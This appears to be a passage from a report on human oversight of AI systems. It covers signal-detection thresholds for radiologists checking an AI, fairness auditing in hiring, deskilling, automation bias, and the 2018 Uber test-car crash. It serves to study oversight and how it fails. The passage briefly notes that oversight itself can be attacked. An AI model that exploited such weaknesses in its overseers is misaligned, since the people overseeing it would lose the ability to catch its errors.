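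This happens because correct readings outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. She fixes 40 errors, so she improves accuracy only if she wrongly changes fewer than 40 of the 950 correct readings, a false alarm rate below about 4.2%.

Her sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and her criterion is about 0.22. She may not be able to improve her sensitivity quickly, but she can change how much evidence she asks for. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the criterion that leaves the fewest errors for a given sensitivity. Applied to the hospital, it is:

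c = ln(right readings / wrong readings) / d' = ln(19) / 2.12 ≈ 1.39

With this criterion, she flags a reading only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Because 95% of readings are right, the evidence must be more than 19 times as likely to come from a wrong reading as from a right one.

She now spoils only about 7 correct readings a day, and accuracy rises to about 96.2%, but she catches only about 37% of the errors, so around 31 of the 50 get through. No other threshold would give her higher accuracy. To improve further, she would have to get better at telling wrong readings from right ones, perhaps with clearer images or more effective training. With a d' of 3 and the best threshold for it, she would catch about 70% of the errors and accuracy would reach 97.9%.

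### When a missed bleed costs ten times as much

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but missing a bleed is usually far more dangerous than reporting one that isn't there. For simplicity, we assume that every AI error is a missed bleed, that every spoiled reading is a false bleed, and that a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as a false one.

Maniscalco and colleagues also give a formula for unequal rewards, which adds the logarithm of the ratio of the two costs:

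c = [ln(19) + ln(1/10)] / 2.12 ≈ 0.30

The best threshold drops from 1.39 to 0.30. The radiologist should now flag any reading with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong. The table compares average daily results, counting 10 points for each error left and 1 for each correct reading spoiled.

| Threshold | c | Errors caught | Errors left | Right readings spoiled | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
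| No overseer | – | 0% | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 500 |
| The radiologist's original threshold | 0.22 | 80% | 10 | 95 | 89.5% | 195 |
| Fewest errors | 1.39 | 37% | 31.4 | 6.8 | 96.2% | 321 |
| Lowest cost | 0.30 | 78% | 11.2 | 82 | 90.7% | 194 |

The radiologist's original threshold is nearly ideal when mistakes are weighted this way, although it looked terrible when the only aim was accuracy. With the same weights, the most accurate threshold gives a total weighted error about two-thirds higher. So nobody can judge her threshold without first deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. That is a medical and ethical judgment, and the hospital should probably make it openly instead of leaving each radiologist to guess.

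In a real reading room, the harm from a wrong override also depends on what the AI reported. If the radiologist wrongly overrides a "clear" result, she reports a bleed that isn't there. If she wrongly overrides a reported bleed, she dismisses a real one, which is ten times worse. Suppose the AI reports 140 bleeds a day, of which 40 are false, and calls 860 scans clear, of which 10 contain a bleed. If only accuracy mattered, she should override reported bleeds more readily (c ≈ 0.43) than clear scans (c ≈ 2.09), because the AI is wrong about reported bleeds much more often. Accounting for the harms reverses the order, with thresholds of about 1.52 for reported bleeds and 1.01 for clear scans. A general instruction to be more sceptical of the AI would lower both thresholds, although the one for reported bleeds should go up.

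### Flagging an error is not the same as fixing it

Unlike in the example, a flag doesn't always fix a wrong reading or always spoil a right one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the American food assistance programme, gives detection and correction separate probabilities. In its main version, an AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and a human reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors among the flagged cases, so only 64% of detectable errors are corrected. When staff reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target whichever probability was cut to 60%. When ordinary review could also find errors in unflagged cases, 25 reached it with the weaker detection and 24 with the weaker correction.

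If the radiologist corrected only 80% of the errors she flagged, she would fix 32 a day instead of 40. On the other hand, a false alarm does no damage if a second radiologist looks at the scan and restores the right reading. The main loss is then time. At her original threshold, she raises 135 flags a day, 95 of them mistaken, and a colleague who spent five minutes on each would need more than eleven hours to check them all.

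### How an overseer's threshold moves

People rarely choose a threshold deliberately, and a system's design can shift it without anyone noticing. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, while others received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without further information. One group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

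The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or sensitivity. But people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people working unaided. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as the unaided group. They were also the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation.

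This experiment shows that two designs can produce the same accuracy but a different mix of mistakes. In a hospital, where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, an evaluation that reported only accuracy could miss a dangerous change. The experiment can't show where a radiologist would set her threshold for AI errors, because the participants were lay people and the signal was a theme in a word puzzle.

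The rarity of errors also affects how well people catch them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that when a target was rarer, people looking for it missed it more often and raised fewer false alarms. This shift is in the right direction if only overall accuracy matters, since people should then require stronger evidence before flagging an error as errors become rarer, but it is in the wrong direction if the hospital most wants to avoid misses. In one of the experiments, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items contained one. Pooling more people's judgments didn't reduce those misses, because the people who spotted the target were usually in the minority. The hospital's AI is wrong only 5% of the time, so a panel of radiologists who all expect it to be right may be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

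### Errors that show only across many cases

Signal detection is simplest to apply when each output is either right or wrong. For example, a scan either shows a bleed or it doesn't, even if nobody is sure at the time. Unfairness is harder to detect because a single case often lacks the information needed to recognise it.

Suppose the hiring tool gives a woman a score of 58 and the company rejects her. The manager can watch her recording and check the transcript, but can't see what score the tool would have given a man with the same answers.

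*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) explains why discrimination is hard to detect. An observer has to judge both that the treatment was unjust and that it happened because of the person's group. Often the observer has no agreed standard of just treatment and no comparison case. For example, someone who sees a civil servant be unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how that civil servant treats everyone else.

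Jakob and colleagues supplied the missing standard in their experiments by teaching participants a rule for deciding from three performance scores whether an employee deserved a pay raise. Participants then reviewed a supervisor panel's decisions, with each employee's name, portrait and scores, and flagged the ones that might be biased. Even with a clear rule, their threshold for flagging a decision varied with harm and with stereotypes about who usually suffers discrimination. Harm had a large effect on how ready people were to see discrimination, but only a small effect on how well they could detect it. The decisions came from people, not an AI, but someone who reviews a hiring tool's scores one at a time could easily do the same, flagging cases that fit a familiar pattern of discrimination and passing over others.

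Comparing groups avoids part of the problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male candidates. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which would signal unfairness if the provider had set a minimum such as 80%. A selection rate describes a group, so a manager could check every application carefully and still miss the gap.

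The comparison needs many cases, though. With ten women and ten men, those rates mean three women and four men get an interview. If all twenty applicants had the same 35% chance, the numbers invited from the two groups would still differ by at least one about four times in five. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the same rates mean 300 and 400 interviews, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

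Even a large gap between groups doesn't prove the tool is unfair, since the groups may differ in relevant experience. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the judgment will often fall to the overseer or a supervisor, and they ask whether the provider's definition of fairness binds the company that uses the tool. Langer, Baum and Schlicker say that applying signal detection to unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Without one, an evaluator can't count hits and misses, because it isn't settled which outputs are wrong.

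Software may make individual cases easier to judge. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that runs alongside a system and warns the user when an output may be unfair. Such a tool could score the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, which would give the manager the comparison she lacks. The paper argues that the monitor could improve oversight and that users might even learn to predict which cases cause trouble. The monitor still needs a definition of fairness, and it could miss a disadvantage caused by something else, such as poor sound from a cheap microphone.

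Group figures can also hide errors, including clinically meaningful ones, as Gaube and colleagues warn. The scan reader could stay at 95% accuracy all month while getting worse on patients who have just had surgery, if it improved slightly on everyone else. The safety officer would see this only by checking those patients separately, and might not think to do so until a radiologist reported a few odd readings. In the hiring case, the technician could find equal selection rates for every group even though one applicant missed out on an interview because of a bad transcript, and only the manager who watched the recording would know.

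## Who should oversee, and what do they need?

A hiring manager who finds a garbled transcript helps the applicant only if she can change the shortlist and is willing to. Sterz and colleagues use observations like this to define a person as an effective overseer if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

### Four conditions

*Causal power* means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* means the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong and what each intervention would lead to. An overseer with *self-control* can choose any available action and carry it through, which takes a clear head and enough attention. An overseer with *fitting intentions* wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others.

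Each condition can be missing while the other three hold. Suppose the hospital's AI misses a bleed, and four radiologists in turn fail to put it right:

- The first sees the bleed and wants to correct the report, but the software sends the AI's reading to the emergency doctors whatever she types. She lacks causal power.
- The second is alert, careful and free to override, but nobody has told him that the AI does badly on blurred scans, and this scan is blurred. He lacks epistemic access.
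- The third knows how the AI fails and has every button she needs, but she is in the fourteenth hour of her shift and cannot keep her mind on the screen. She lacks self-control.
- The fourth could find and fix the bleed, but the hospital pays him per scan and he signs whatever the AI reports. He lacks fitting intentions.

Bad intentions can also make an overseer dangerous. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

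The EU's AI Act covers the first three conditions better than the last. Its provisions on overriding and stopping a system give overseers causal power, and its provisions on understanding the system and its output give them epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act about overseers' intentions, though they note that its heavy penalties encourage compliance. A hospital could therefore give the fourth radiologist the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires, and the radiologist might still not check the scans.

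### Responsibility plus good intentions

Sterz and colleagues summarize their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". They define a morally responsible person as one who meets the first three of their four conditions, and fitting intentions are the fourth. The slogan therefore follows from their definitions, so anyone who doubts it has to question those definitions.

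A radiologist who arrives drunk and signs off a scan without noticing a bleed is a problem for the definition of responsibility. She had no self-control at the time, so by the definition she was not responsible, but most patients would hold her responsible. Philosophers often trace the blame in such cases to an earlier moment when the person did have control, here the decision to drink before a shift. That seems right, but it means that a person can deserve blame for missing a bleed she was in no state to catch. The fact that a hospital could fairly blame its overseers therefore doesn't show that they are effective.

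Another weakness of the definition of effectiveness is that it's often hard to tell in advance whether an overseer meets it. Sterz and colleagues say that overseers have enough epistemic access as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives, but often the only way to find out whether a radiologist knows enough is to count the errors she misses. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the AI's advice less when it would help them most. A radiologist who makes this mistake could be sober, well trained, well-meaning and free to override the AI, and still not notice that anything was wrong.

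Himmelreich concludes that decision-makers who recognise this limit should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. For the hospital, that would mean accepting all 50 wrong readings a day, which makes sense only if the radiologists' overrides do more harm than good. Sterz and colleagues could reply that the radiologist lacks epistemic access. That reply preserves their definition, but it also shows that the four conditions are better for explaining why oversight failed than for proving in advance that it will succeed. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the terms vague and do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough.

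Another difficulty is that Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness for one person at a time. After the change in scanner settings, for example, the safety officer could see the pattern but needed the governance committee to restrict the AI. Neither met all four conditions alone, but together they could deal with the fault. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions, and say their definition could be adapted to groups.

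### What helps and what hinders

Sterz and colleagues sort the influences on an overseer into the design of the system, the traits and states of the person, and the working environment. Their examples affect the conditions like this:

| Condition | What helps | What hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ways to intervene, an adaptable system, training, expertise in the task | Time pressure |
| Epistemic access | An adaptable and understandable system, readable inputs and outputs, preselected cases, training, expertise, conscientiousness, motivation, good job design, independent thinking, accountability | Exhaustion, automation bias, time pressure |
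| Self-control | Training, conscientiousness, motivation, good job design, accountability | Exhaustion, automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | Training, conscientiousness, motivation, good job design, accountability | Exhaustion, automation bias, role conflicts, sometimes accountability |

Training is the only item that helps with all four. System design appears only in the first two rows, so the company that sells the scan reader can give radiologists an override button and clear explanations, but the hospital has to maintain their attention and motivation. Sterz and colleagues offer the table as a way of thinking through a case, and say many of its links still need empirical research.

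An adaptable system might let the overseer slow down its output or display more information. Preselection instead reduces what she has to look at. For example, a support tool could set aside the job applicants whom the AI has obviously assessed fairly, leaving her more time for the rest. But she then depends on the tool, because she will never see an unfair score that it set aside by mistake.

Accountability can improve oversight or weaken it. A radiologist who expects to explain her decisions may look more carefully. But if the hospital requires a written report when she overrides the AI and nothing when she accepts its reading, the requirement may raise her threshold for overriding, in the signal detection sense. She may then let a doubtful reading stand because she can't yet justify changing it.

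Job design affects three of the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues draw on a model from work psychology in which people find a job more motivating if it uses varied skills, involves completing a whole piece of work, seems important, gives them some freedom and lets them see how well they are doing. Checking an AI that is right 95% of the time can easily lack several of these qualities. Overseers in a badly designed job may stop checking the outputs, or override correct ones to feel needed.

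### Experts in the task and experts in AI failure

An organisation can assign oversight to domain experts, who know the work the AI does, or to people it has trained to detect AI failures. A radiologist can tell blood from a calcium deposit on a scan. A specialist in AI failures may be unable to, but would know to check the error rate after a software update, or to ask whether the AI was trained on scans from similar patients.

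Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed a drawback of domain expertise in four workshops, reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. The 12 participants, in groups of three, were students and researchers in computer science or psychology with grading experience. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on two exercises with 41 student answers apiece. They then discussed the experience and, in a second session, designed an interface on paper.

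Most of the graders began by regrading every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. With 82 answers, they had less than 15 seconds for each. They later judged this inefficient and moved towards checking only some answers, such as those with zero or full marks, unusual ones, or those from students who had only just failed. Some picked the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

Participants described feeling useless, bored and frustrated. Their feelings depended partly on which errors they looked for. One participant searched for undeserved points and felt bad about lowering students' grades. Another in the same group tried to stop students from failing because of an AI mistake and had a better experience. This could affect safety as well as morale if overseers look for errors that are more pleasant to correct and leave others in place.

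Several groups tried to design interfaces that would keep them from doing the old job. Two removed the accept-or-reject decision for individual tests, because it tempted them to grade each one. Others wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, and one group added a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. Faas and colleagues warn that making an AI seem human may help overseers feel connected but can also bias them towards it.

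The workshops collected experiences and ideas, but did not measure how many grading errors people caught. They also had no comparison group trained in AI failures, so people with that training might also end up grading, or might avoid it but miss errors that only a subject expert could see. It probably makes sense to divide the work by type of oversight, with domain experts checking individual outputs and people who understand AI failures looking for patterns across many outputs.

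### Three months as an overseer

Twenty minutes is too short to show what oversight is like as a regular job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course gave 159 students an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

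One researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings. The tutors also attended workshops after six and twelve weeks and filled in four questionnaires. In week 9 the researchers changed the review interface, adding five features:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a way to save conversations for later
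- a way to send messages to students

They also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback up to that point.

The tutors did not find the work especially hard. They had plenty of freedom and a manageable load, partly because they could skip most of the 2,493 interactions. But they complained that the work was repetitive, that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything, and that it kept them apart from the students they had taken the job to help. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Despite the practice, only one tutor's sense of mastery rose between weeks 5 and 9, and some tutors' ratings fell.

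After the changes, mastery ratings rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. But all except one rated the work as equally or less connected to other people than before, even though they praised the sharing page for its sense of community. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made the tutors notice the connection that had been missing.

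The tutors remained uncertain about their impact, with good reason. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, so the feedback changed the assistant only once in three months. The tutors had very little of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and a better interface could not have given them more.

The tutors also lacked a common standard. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. An interface can show overseers where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that someone with authority over the system has to decide what it should do. Otherwise, whoever opens a conversation makes that decision.

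The study is small, and all the tutors were advanced students in computing-related subjects. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, near the end of the semester, when their other work was increasing. The changes were introduced together, so their effects are hard to separate. The study examined how the tutors experienced the job, not how many of the assistant's errors they found. Still, dull work with no visible result is probably common wherever people review large numbers of AI conversations after they end.

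### Users, independent reviewers and the people affected

The person who uses an AI is often the easiest choice of overseer. A radiologist reporting a scan, for example, already has it open, knows the patient's history and can act before any harm occurs. But she also has other scans to report, and she has seen the AI's answer. Sterz and colleagues describe how such a first impression acts as an anchor. A judge who sees a high risk score becomes more likely to consider the defendant dangerous and to notice evidence that supports the score.

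One remedy is to have the radiologist record her own reading before she sees the AI's. Sterz and colleagues report that forcing people to think about a case first seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, although users like such systems less. Recording a reading first also takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

An independent reviewer has no list to finish and can look at the scan without the AI's reading. But reviewing all of the day's 1,000 scans at five minutes each would take more than 83 hours. Reviewing a random 50 would take a little over four hours, but would include only two or three of the day's 50 wrong readings on average. Over several months, these samples are enough to estimate how often the AI goes wrong. Sampling protects very few individual patients, though, so the hospital still needs the radiologist to check each reading.

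Reviewers can also lose their independence gradually. Some tutors valued reviewing conversations because they learned from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues see a danger in this, since people who learn their standards from a system are less able to judge it.

The people affected by a decision are a third group who could oversee it. A job applicant could spot a garbled transcript of her own answers in seconds, while a manager would have to watch a ten-minute recording to find the error. She also has a strong reason to report it. The patient with an insulin pump described by Gaube and colleagues can act on a problem as well as notice it.

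Most affected people have much less power than that patient. They also see only their own case, and many don't know that an AI was involved. Some can't check the AI's output at all, such as patients who have a head scan for a possible bleed. Their intentions also fit the role only in part. An applicant whose score is too high is unlikely to complain, so a company that relied on applicants alone would hear mostly about errors that hurt them.

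A better arrangement is for affected people to report problems and for assigned overseers to investigate them. In the tutor study, Faas and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which students share conversations they want a tutor to look at. Tutors would get more varied work and closer contact with students, but they would still have to sample other conversations to find mistakes the students didn't recognise.

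### Losing the skill to oversee

Using an AI may weaken the skill that people need to oversee it. For example, when a tool reliably marks whatever matters, doctors get less practice at finding it themselves and may start to wait for the mark. But when the AI misses something, there is no mark, and the doctor has to find it without help.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date.

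The comparison covered only examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. On days when the AI was switched on, the rate was 25.3%, which was also below the original unaided rate, though that difference could be due to chance.

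The design can't show that AI caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods with different patients, and although they adjusted for age and sex, other differences may remain. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists and nearly doubled the number of examinations in the study. The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, so they couldn't check whether doctors had started to look more quickly. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

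Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published response titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, instead call the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the AI does well and direct their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

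A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
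|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' rise to 39.5% was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors showed no clear change in unaided skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with 24% lower to 12% higher odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed, so a modest loss is possible. Doctors also judged polyp size by eye, and some of the less experienced ones did very few examinations in the last phase.

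Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped using AI, while the Polish study tested doctors who still used it on other days. Any loss may therefore be temporary. That fits the Polish timescale, since in three months doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are more likely to change how they pay attention than to forget how to find an adenoma. This would be little help to a hospital that uses its AI every day, because its doctors would stay in the same position as the Polish ones.

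Evidence that AI erodes clinical skill is still thin. The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. But van de Sande and colleagues suggest precautions that make sense even if the effect is small, including regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. The hospital could hide the AI's reading on one scan in ten until the radiologist has committed to her own, while still letting the AI move urgent scans up the list. That would give its radiologists 100 unaided readings a day between them, and an early warning if their accuracy started to fall.

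### Several overseers and the relations between them

How much a second overseer helps depends largely on how the two combine their judgments. Suppose the radiologist who flags 80% of wrong readings and 10% of right ones is joined by a colleague with the same rates, and that, unrealistically, their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Errors left | Right readings spoiled | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
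| One radiologist decides | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Either of two can override | 2 | 181 | 183 |
| Both must agree to override | 18 | 10 | 28 |

If all mistakes count equally, requiring agreement is far better. If a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a spoiled reading, the three rules perform within about 6% of each other, so the hospital gains almost nothing by paying for a second radiologist. The gains would probably be even smaller in practice, because both radiologists look at the same images and may have seen the same AI reading.

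Two radiologists who talk to each other can do better than any of these rules, because one may have noticed a faint bright patch and the other may know that the patient had surgery last week. Banks (2026) goes further and argues that relations among people matter more to oversight than the pairing of one human with one machine.

The tutor study gives that view some support. The tutors needed the lecturer to set a standard and act on their feedback, and they wanted contact with the students. A better match between each tutor and the assistant would not have given them any of this. The hospital's safety officer and governance committee depend on the radiologists in a similar way.

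Good relations can't replace individual ability, though. A radiologist working at night with good colleagues on call still has to see the bleed, or at least be unsure enough to wake one of them. The relational view is most convincing for problems that no single person can both detect and fix, and for disagreements about what the AI should do.

Overseers may also build these relations themselves when nobody provides them. Tutors were already sharing anonymised conversations with one another through private channels before Faas and colleagues added the sharing page. Radiologists might do the same with puzzling scans, so a hospital has both privacy and safety reasons to give them an official place to share them.

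## In what ways does oversight fail?

A radiologist with good colleagues and a working override button can still miss a bleed. Her report looks the same whether she never received last year's scan, overlooked a bright patch, or mistook blood for calcium. Each cause needs a different remedy, so this section sorts failures by where the oversight cycle broke. The order mostly follows the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues set out for monitoring and intervention.

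### Where the cycle breaks

In this example, a patient moved during a head scan and blurred the images, which makes the hospital's AI unreliable.

| What goes wrong | In the hospital | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning sign never reaches the overseer | The software records the blur in a log that radiologists can't open | Better displays and alerts |
| The overseer misses the sign | A warning appears on screen, but the radiologist is on her 90th scan and doesn't notice it | Fewer competing tasks, clearer warnings |
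| The overseer misreads the sign | She sees the warning but thinks the blur is too slight to matter | Training, clear standards, feedback on past cases |
| The overseer can't act on the sign | She wants a repeat scan, but the scanner is out of service until morning | Authority, time, a workable fallback |
| The intervention does harm | She overrides a correct reading, and the patient has needless treatment | A second opinion before any drastic step |

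Automation can hide the signs of a fault from its operator. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller may compensate for a growing fault and keep the readings normal until it no longer can. The operator then learns of the problem late, when it is harder to fix.

An intervention can cause harm without being a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) mentions an Uber test car operator who took the wheel to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked one. That was probably the better of two bad outcomes, but a simple count of crashes after human takeovers would include it as a failure.

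Oversight can also itself be a target of attack.

### Why people accept wrong outputs

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A radiologist makes an error of omission if she misses a bleed because the AI didn't flag it and she didn't look for one herself. She makes an error of commission if she reports a bleed because the AI flagged a calcium deposit as blood, even though an old scan on her other screen shows the same spot.

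Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and attributed both errors mainly to how overseers divide their attention. An overseer with several tasks spends less time on the one that the machine seems to have under control. She may not look at the underlying images, or she may look without taking them in. The second possibility makes a mistake harder to investigate, because a record that she opened the images doesn't show that she examined them.

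The habit also reinforces itself. If the radiologist skips a check and the AI is right, as it is 95% of the time, she saves a minute and nothing bad happens. If the AI is wrong, she may not find out for weeks. She therefore learns to see checking as a waste of time. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice or instructions alone don't reliably prevent it.

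Overseers are biased when they let an AI's output replace their own examination, but agreeing with the AI is not in itself a sign of bias.

### Why attention fades

Automation bias often affects busy people, but people with almost nothing to do also have trouble monitoring for long periods. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. After about half an hour, they missed noticeably more of the jumps.

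Psychologists still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch. Sustained watching may tire them, or it may occupy them so little that their minds drift. Part of the decline may also occur because people learn that signals are rare and raise their threshold for reporting one.

Bainbridge found it ironic that engineers automate a job because people do it unreliably, and then ask a person to watch the machine for hours, which people do even less reliably. If the machine also makes decisions faster or from more information than the person can handle, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. The person also loses skill through disuse, which makes the problem worse.

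Sterz and colleagues argue that an uneventful job can make oversight ineffective even when the overseer is willing. They imagine someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person can't help thinking about something else. Telling that person to concentrate would do little good, so the organisation would have to change the job.

### Why better systems can make errors harder to catch

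Decades of research on monitoring show that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails, according to the NTSB. Complacency, or paying too little attention to an automated system, has been found in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

Part of the effect doesn't depend on boredom or misplaced trust. Suppose the vendor improves the hospital's AI so that it gets 5 of 1,000 readings wrong instead of 50, while the radiologist's sensitivity stays at 2.12. If she wants the fewest total errors, the formula used earlier moves her best threshold from 1.39 to 2.49:

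c = ln(995 / 5) / 2.12 ≈ 2.49

She now catches about 8% of the AI's errors, down from 37%. Because there are so few errors to find, she needs very strong evidence before an override is likely to do more good than harm. If a missed bleed counts ten times as much as a spoiled reading, her catch rate at the best threshold still falls, from 78% to about 36%.

Reduced attention and practice make the drop steeper. If ten radiologists share the scans equally, each used to see five wrong readings a day and now sees one every two days. They see few examples of errors and have little reason to expect one in the next scan.

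Patients are still better off, because even if the radiologists stopped checking altogether, 5 errors a day would get through, compared with about 11 before at the threshold that best protected patients. A tenfold improvement in the AI can leave more errors uncorrected only if the overseers used to catch more than 90% of them. The danger comes when designers remove other safeguards because they assume overseers will keep catching errors at the old rate.

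### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
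| 5.6 | The car's radar detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software changed its classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency, held off braking for one second and gave no alert |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded as the car began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

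The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently, and it relied on the operator during that second.

Oversight failed at the step where the operator should have noticed the woman. Street lights lit her path, nothing blocked the view, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see her and start to respond. The car's warning failed at an earlier step, because it came too late for anyone to use.

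Uber had removed other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had cut each crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Uber also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

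Cameras inside the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, although it usually checked only after someone reported a possible breach. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself and earned a performance reward in the last three months of 2017.

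After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. Both changes help the operator notice hazards. Uber also removed the delay before emergency braking, which reduces the harm if the operator misses a hazard.

### When the arrangement is at fault

Some arrangements make oversight likely to fail no matter who the overseer is. Suppose the hospital has only two radiologists to approve all 1,000 of the AI's readings in an eight-hour shift. Even without breaks, each has less than a minute per scan. A doctor approves every report, but mostly as a formality. Gaube and colleagues warn that such oversight can create an illusion of control, which may be worse than having no overseer if it persuades the hospital to drop other checks. People can develop a similar habit of approval when AI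 agents ask for permission many times an hour.

Adding overseers can help, but only if each knows what the others are doing. In the hiring case, an applicant with a garbled transcript could have two official overseers, neither of whom checks her case. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Uber's second operator was probably more useful because the two people in the car had different tasks. The NTSB suggests that a second person also reminds the driver of her duties.

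Incentives can favour agreeing with the AI even when nobody sets a target for speed. A radiologist who wrongly overrides the AI is clearly responsible for the mistake, but if she accepts a wrong reading, part of the blame falls on the software, and colleagues may say that anyone would have done the same. A radiologist thinking mainly of her career would therefore override the AI less often than her patients need. A hospital can reduce this pressure by reviewing harmful acceptances as seriously as harmful overrides.

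### Michigan's fraud findings

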